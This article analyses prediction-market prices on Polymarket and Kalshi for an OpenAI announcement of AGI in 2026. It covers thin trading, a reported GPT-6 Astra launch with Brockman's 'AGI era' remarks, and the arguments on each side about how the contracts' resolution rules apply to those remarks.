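In December 2025, The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI the following year. The other surviving Polymarket prices come from the spring of 2026:

| Date | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| April 18 | about 21.5 cents |
| April 25 | 19 cents |
| April 27 | 16 cents |
| May 14 | 14 cents |
| June 3 | 12 cents |
| Mid-June | 13 cents |

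The first two come from Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, which tracks the market and showed the price falling 2.5 points over the week to April 25. If traders had thought an announcement equally likely at any time in the rest of the year, the price would have fallen from 21.5 cents to about 17 by mid-June simply because less time remained. It fell to 13, so something else probably lowered it too.

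The end of the AGI clause is one possible cause. OpenAI and Microsoft published their amended agreement on April 27, and Yes was three cents cheaper that day than two days earlier. But the April 27 price may have been recorded before the news came out, and Yes had already fallen three cents around April 23, when there was no such news.

In mid-May, a summary on Polymarket's page for *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) attributed the low price partly to an "independent verification panel" that would have to approve any AGI claim. The market's rule had never included such a panel, and the same summary mentioned that a new Microsoft deal had removed the AGI terms. Traders who believed the summary would have underestimated the chance of Yes.

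### The 33% high

In the 91 days to mid-June, the market ranged from 10% to 33%. Since Yes was at about 21.5 cents on April 18 and lower at every later date in the table, the high probably came between mid-March and mid-April, unless it was a brief spike afterwards.

No known remark by an OpenAI executive would explain it. Octagon AI, a site of machine-written market analysis, quotes Altman as saying on February 22 that AGI felt "pretty close at this point". That was about three weeks before the 91 days began, and "close" means that OpenAI hadn't reached AGI. The site also reports that he suggested on an earlier occasion that AGI might already have "whooshed by" without much effect on society. That was closer to a claim that AGI had been achieved, but it was too vague to establish who had built it or when.

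At the end of March there was a public argument over what AGI means. Fortune (2026) described a test by researchers including Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The test divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, and GPT-5 had scored 57%, well below an educated adult. The debate may have drawn traders' attention to AGI, but a low score from outside researchers gave them little reason to buy Yes.

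A better explanation may be that very little money was needed to move the price. Kalshi had a contract on whether any company would announce AGI before July 1, 2026, and its price was also volatile in the same weeks. According to Octagon AI, it rose from 5% to 14% on March 28, fell from 16% to 7% on April 1, fell from 14% to 6% on April 5 and returned to 14% the next day. Octagon AI found no news that explained any of these moves. On many days nobody traded the contract.

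Polymarket's contract was similarly quiet. Orrery recorded $6 of trading in the 24 hours before its April 25 snapshot, and the visible buy and sell orders at all prices totaled $8,600. To lift Yes from 20 cents to 33, a buyer had to take every Yes share on offer between those prices. Given the size of that total, this would have cost a few thousand dollars at most, and perhaps only a few hundred. A single buyer could have produced the 33% high, and the price would have dropped back once other traders placed new orders.

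The trade lists show that few people set the price. Around May 20, Struct recorded one account buying 3,135 No shares at 88 cents over roughly two days. The purchase came to about $2,770, equal to 4% of all trading in the contract's first six and a half months. Small lots of Yes had sold for 15 cents just before, and most sold for 11 to 13 cents afterwards. The 25 most recent entries, covering the six days to June 11, totaled only about $276. One account sold Yes at 13 cents in eight of them, and another sold No at 88 cents in six, which amounts to offering 12 cents for Yes. The "12% to 13%" of early June therefore largely reflected the prices at which two accounts were willing to trade.

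The price still has some use, because anyone who thought 13 cents was badly wrong could have traded against it. But with only about $9,000 of orders in the book, traders could make little profit by correcting it, so they had little reason to study the question closely.

### The Astra briefing

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model designed to do professional work directly inside other software. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), an Axios story, describes the company's briefing for reporters. Brockman called Astra a "generational leap" and said that people could eventually see it as the arrival of AGI. He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. On whether Astra marked that arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model." He ended the briefing with "Welcome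 to the AGI era."

When asked whether this was a formal declaration, OpenAI president Brockman reportedly described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The AGI clause was gone, so he could treat the definition as subjective.

Altman had dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" only days before Astra's launch, according to a summary of The Guardian's coverage in AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*. The summary also quotes OpenAI's description of Astra as the "world's most intelligent and aligned model", which compares Astra with other models but doesn't claim that OpenAI has built AGI.

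Brockman also posted on X that with Astra's launch, ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning that it could no longer separate the best systems. ARC-AGI-3 is a successor to the puzzle benchmark that o3 did well on in 2024. Its organizers, who had tested Astra themselves, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it was meaningful progress, but "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Chollet had said much the same about o3.

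*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang wrote on X on September 6 that Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. He had deleted an earlier post that put the number at 300,000. Huang's statement was plainer than anything Brockman is known to have said, but it doesn't count under Polymarket's rule because he doesn't represent OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips.

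### What happened on Polymarket

The market's reaction is unknown. No Polymarket price from after September 3 has turned up, nor has any added context, proposed resolution, dispute or vote. The last available records date from June, when the contract was open, so whether it is still open is also unknown.

The oracle's timetable narrows the possibilities a little. If somebody proposed Yes on the evening of the briefing and nobody objected, the market would have resolved within hours. If the proposal went through two disputes and a vote, token holders would probably have decided by mid-September. If nobody proposed anything, Brockman's words could still be used as evidence after the deadline, when somebody would propose No and Yes holders could dispute it.

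The small size of the market makes that last possibility plausible. Suppose a trader held 1,000 Yes shares worth 13 cents each. A Yes resolution would have raised their value by $870, while a rejected proposal would have cost the trader the typical bond of $750. Proposing Yes was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success was at least 750/(870 + 750), or about 46%. With 10,000 shares the threshold falls to about 8%, but few traders in this contract probably held that many. And if the contract was limited to approved proposers, as ClearMarket's listing indicates, most traders holding shares couldn't have proposed an answer.

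That autumn, Yes could still win in two ways. Token holders might accept the September remarks, or OpenAI might say something clearer before the end of the year. A trader who gave the first a 25% chance, and the second an 8% chance if the first failed, would value a Yes share at 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.08, or 31 cents. Of that, 25 cents depended on how token holders would interpret a sentence Brockman had already spoken.

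### The case for Yes

Brockman is OpenAI's president and was speaking at one of the company's product launches, so he almost certainly counted as "an official representative."

The rule doesn't require a formal announcement. Polymarket could have written a stricter condition, as it did for the 2024 GPT-5 contract, which excluded interviews. A Yes holder could argue that "announces", in its ordinary sense, includes telling a group of reporters something knowing that they will publish it. On that reading, it wouldn't matter whether Brockman accepted the label "formal declaration", because the rule doesn't use that phrase.

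The tense also fits, since "Welcome to the AGI era" makes little sense from someone who thinks that AGI is still to come. Brockman believed that OpenAI *had reached* AGI, whereas Altman was confident in January 2025 that the company knew how to build it.

The rule's second source is "a consensus of credible reporting". The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Brockman told reporters Astra qualifies as AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) treated his remark as one of the company's boldest claims yet. Axios quoted "Welcome to the AGI era" in its headline and attributed the words to OpenAI, not to Brockman alone. A token holder who read only the headlines could easily have concluded that OpenAI had announced AGI.

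### The case for No

Brockman presented the central claim as his own belief and left customers to decide whether it was true, which weakens the case for Yes. Companies don't normally announce things that way. Because AGI has no agreed test, stating a personal belief about it is less odd than stating one about whether an airline has opened a new route, but it still isn't the company's position.

He hedged twice in his most specific sentence, "I think it might be about this model." That leaves open whether Astra is AGI, and the rule requires OpenAI to say that it *has created* AGI. "AGI era" is even vaguer, because people can use the phrase to describe the present without claiming to have built AGI.

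Brockman didn't make a formal declaration when a reporter gave him the chance. The exchange is evidence of what he had meant by his earlier remarks, even if a Yes holder can say that the rule didn't require formality. If he had intended to announce on OpenAI's behalf that it had created AGI, the natural answer would have been yes. Altman's comment also suggests that OpenAI wasn't making such an announcement, since it would be strange for a company to announce that it had achieved what its chief executive had just called an irrelevant marketing term.

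Press reports agreed that Brockman said "AGI era", but they were less united than the headlines suggest on whether OpenAI had announced that it had created AGI. Axios gave its page a more cautious title for browsers and search engines than its headline, writing that OpenAI "says it may represent AGI". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, first answered "yes" to whether AGI had arrived, on Brockman's authority, and then changed the answer to "yes-ish".

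Both sides can accept every reported fact and still disagree about whether a president's personal belief, voiced at an official briefing, counts as the company's announcement. The No reading fits the text only slightly better, because the rule requires OpenAI to make the announcement and Brockman took care to present the claim as his own. A full transcript could make the Yes reading just as strong. The Next Web's account is firmer than Axios's, and if Brockman explicitly said that Astra is AGI, the word "personally" would be weak support for No.

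Voters might not choose the better reading anyway, because each has a reason to vote the way they expect the majority to vote. The headlines would have been the easiest thing for them all to coordinate on.

### Kalshi's stricter rules

Kalshi has run its own contracts on OpenAI, and those for 2024 and 2025 resolved No, as Polymarket's did. The current one has three deadlines. It resolves Yes if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI", and Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives its only source of verification as OpenAI. Octagon AI recorded one set of prices around the start of March 2026, and Solflare listed another on April 3:

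| Deadline | Around the start of March | April 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 16% | 15% |
| Before 2028 | 28% | 26% |
| Before 2030 | 48% | 44% |

The differences between the April prices show when traders expected an announcement. They put the chance of a first announcement in 2027 at 26 − 15, or 11 points. If OpenAI made no announcement in 2026, which had an 85% chance, the chance of one in 2027 was therefore 11/85, or 13%. The same calculation for 2028 and 2029 together gives 18/74, or 24%, again about 13% a year. The 15% for 2026 covered only the nine months that remained, equivalent to a yearly rate of almost 20%. Traders therefore thought an announcement somewhat more likely in 2026 than in any later year, although by then the expert panel had made a formal declaration less rewarding.

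These prices give only rough probabilities. In early March a Yes share for the 2030 deadline cost 48 cents and a No share 57, a total of $1.05 for a pair that pays $1. Any probability between 43% and 48% was consistent with those quotes, so the fall to 44% in April may not reflect a change in traders' estimates.

Brockman's words would have been less likely to count toward a Yes on Kalshi. The OpenAI contract there relies on the company for verification and does not mention press reports, so The Next Web's headline would not have helped a Yes holder much. OpenAI's own account of the briefing, or its launch post, would have had to contain the claim.

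Kalshi's contract on any company requires an explicit, official statement and rules out phrases such as "AGI-level". "AGI era" isn't on the list of excluded phrases, but it isn't an explicit statement that OpenAI reached AGI either. Fried's report that Brockman believed OpenAI had "reached" AGI uses a verb that the rule accepts, and Axios is an accepted source. However, the verb is in Fried's paraphrase, and a personal belief would still have to count as an official company announcement. By contrast, Manifold's play-money market on Roose's prediction named Brockman and required only a claim, so the same briefing in 2025 would very likely have resolved it Yes.

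The any-company rule also bars trading by people with inside information and by employees of the news organizations it relies on. The ban would cover an OpenAI employee who knew what Brockman planned to say and an Axios reporter who heard it before publication.

It is unclear how Kalshi treated the briefing, as is the outcome on Polymarket. No ruling has turned up for either contract. The any-company contract closes early after a qualifying announcement, so if it was still open in late September, Kalshi had not accepted the remark. Solflare lists that contract as trading, at 64% for an announcement before 2029 and 73% before 2031, but the listing is undated. Those prices are higher than the last trades as of early April, which were at 59% and 61% respectively.

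### Other companies

Kalshi's two contracts give a rough estimate of the chance that another company announces AGI in 2026 and OpenAI doesn't. In early April, traders put an announcement by any company before 2027 at 28% and one by OpenAI at 15%, a gap of 13 points. If anything, the gap should be an underestimate, because the any-company rule is harder to satisfy. But the any-company prices were inconsistent with each other. The last trade for a deadline of January 1, 2028 was at 50%, and the last for April 1, 2028 was at 46%, although any announcement that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. The two trades probably took place on different days, and nobody had updated the older price.

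No Polymarket contract from 2024, 2025 or 2026 has been found on whether xAI, Google or companies in general would announce AGI. Huang's post would not have settled Kalshi's any-company contract either. Huang can speak for Nvidia, but he was claiming AGI for OpenAI's model, and the rule requires a company to announce its own.
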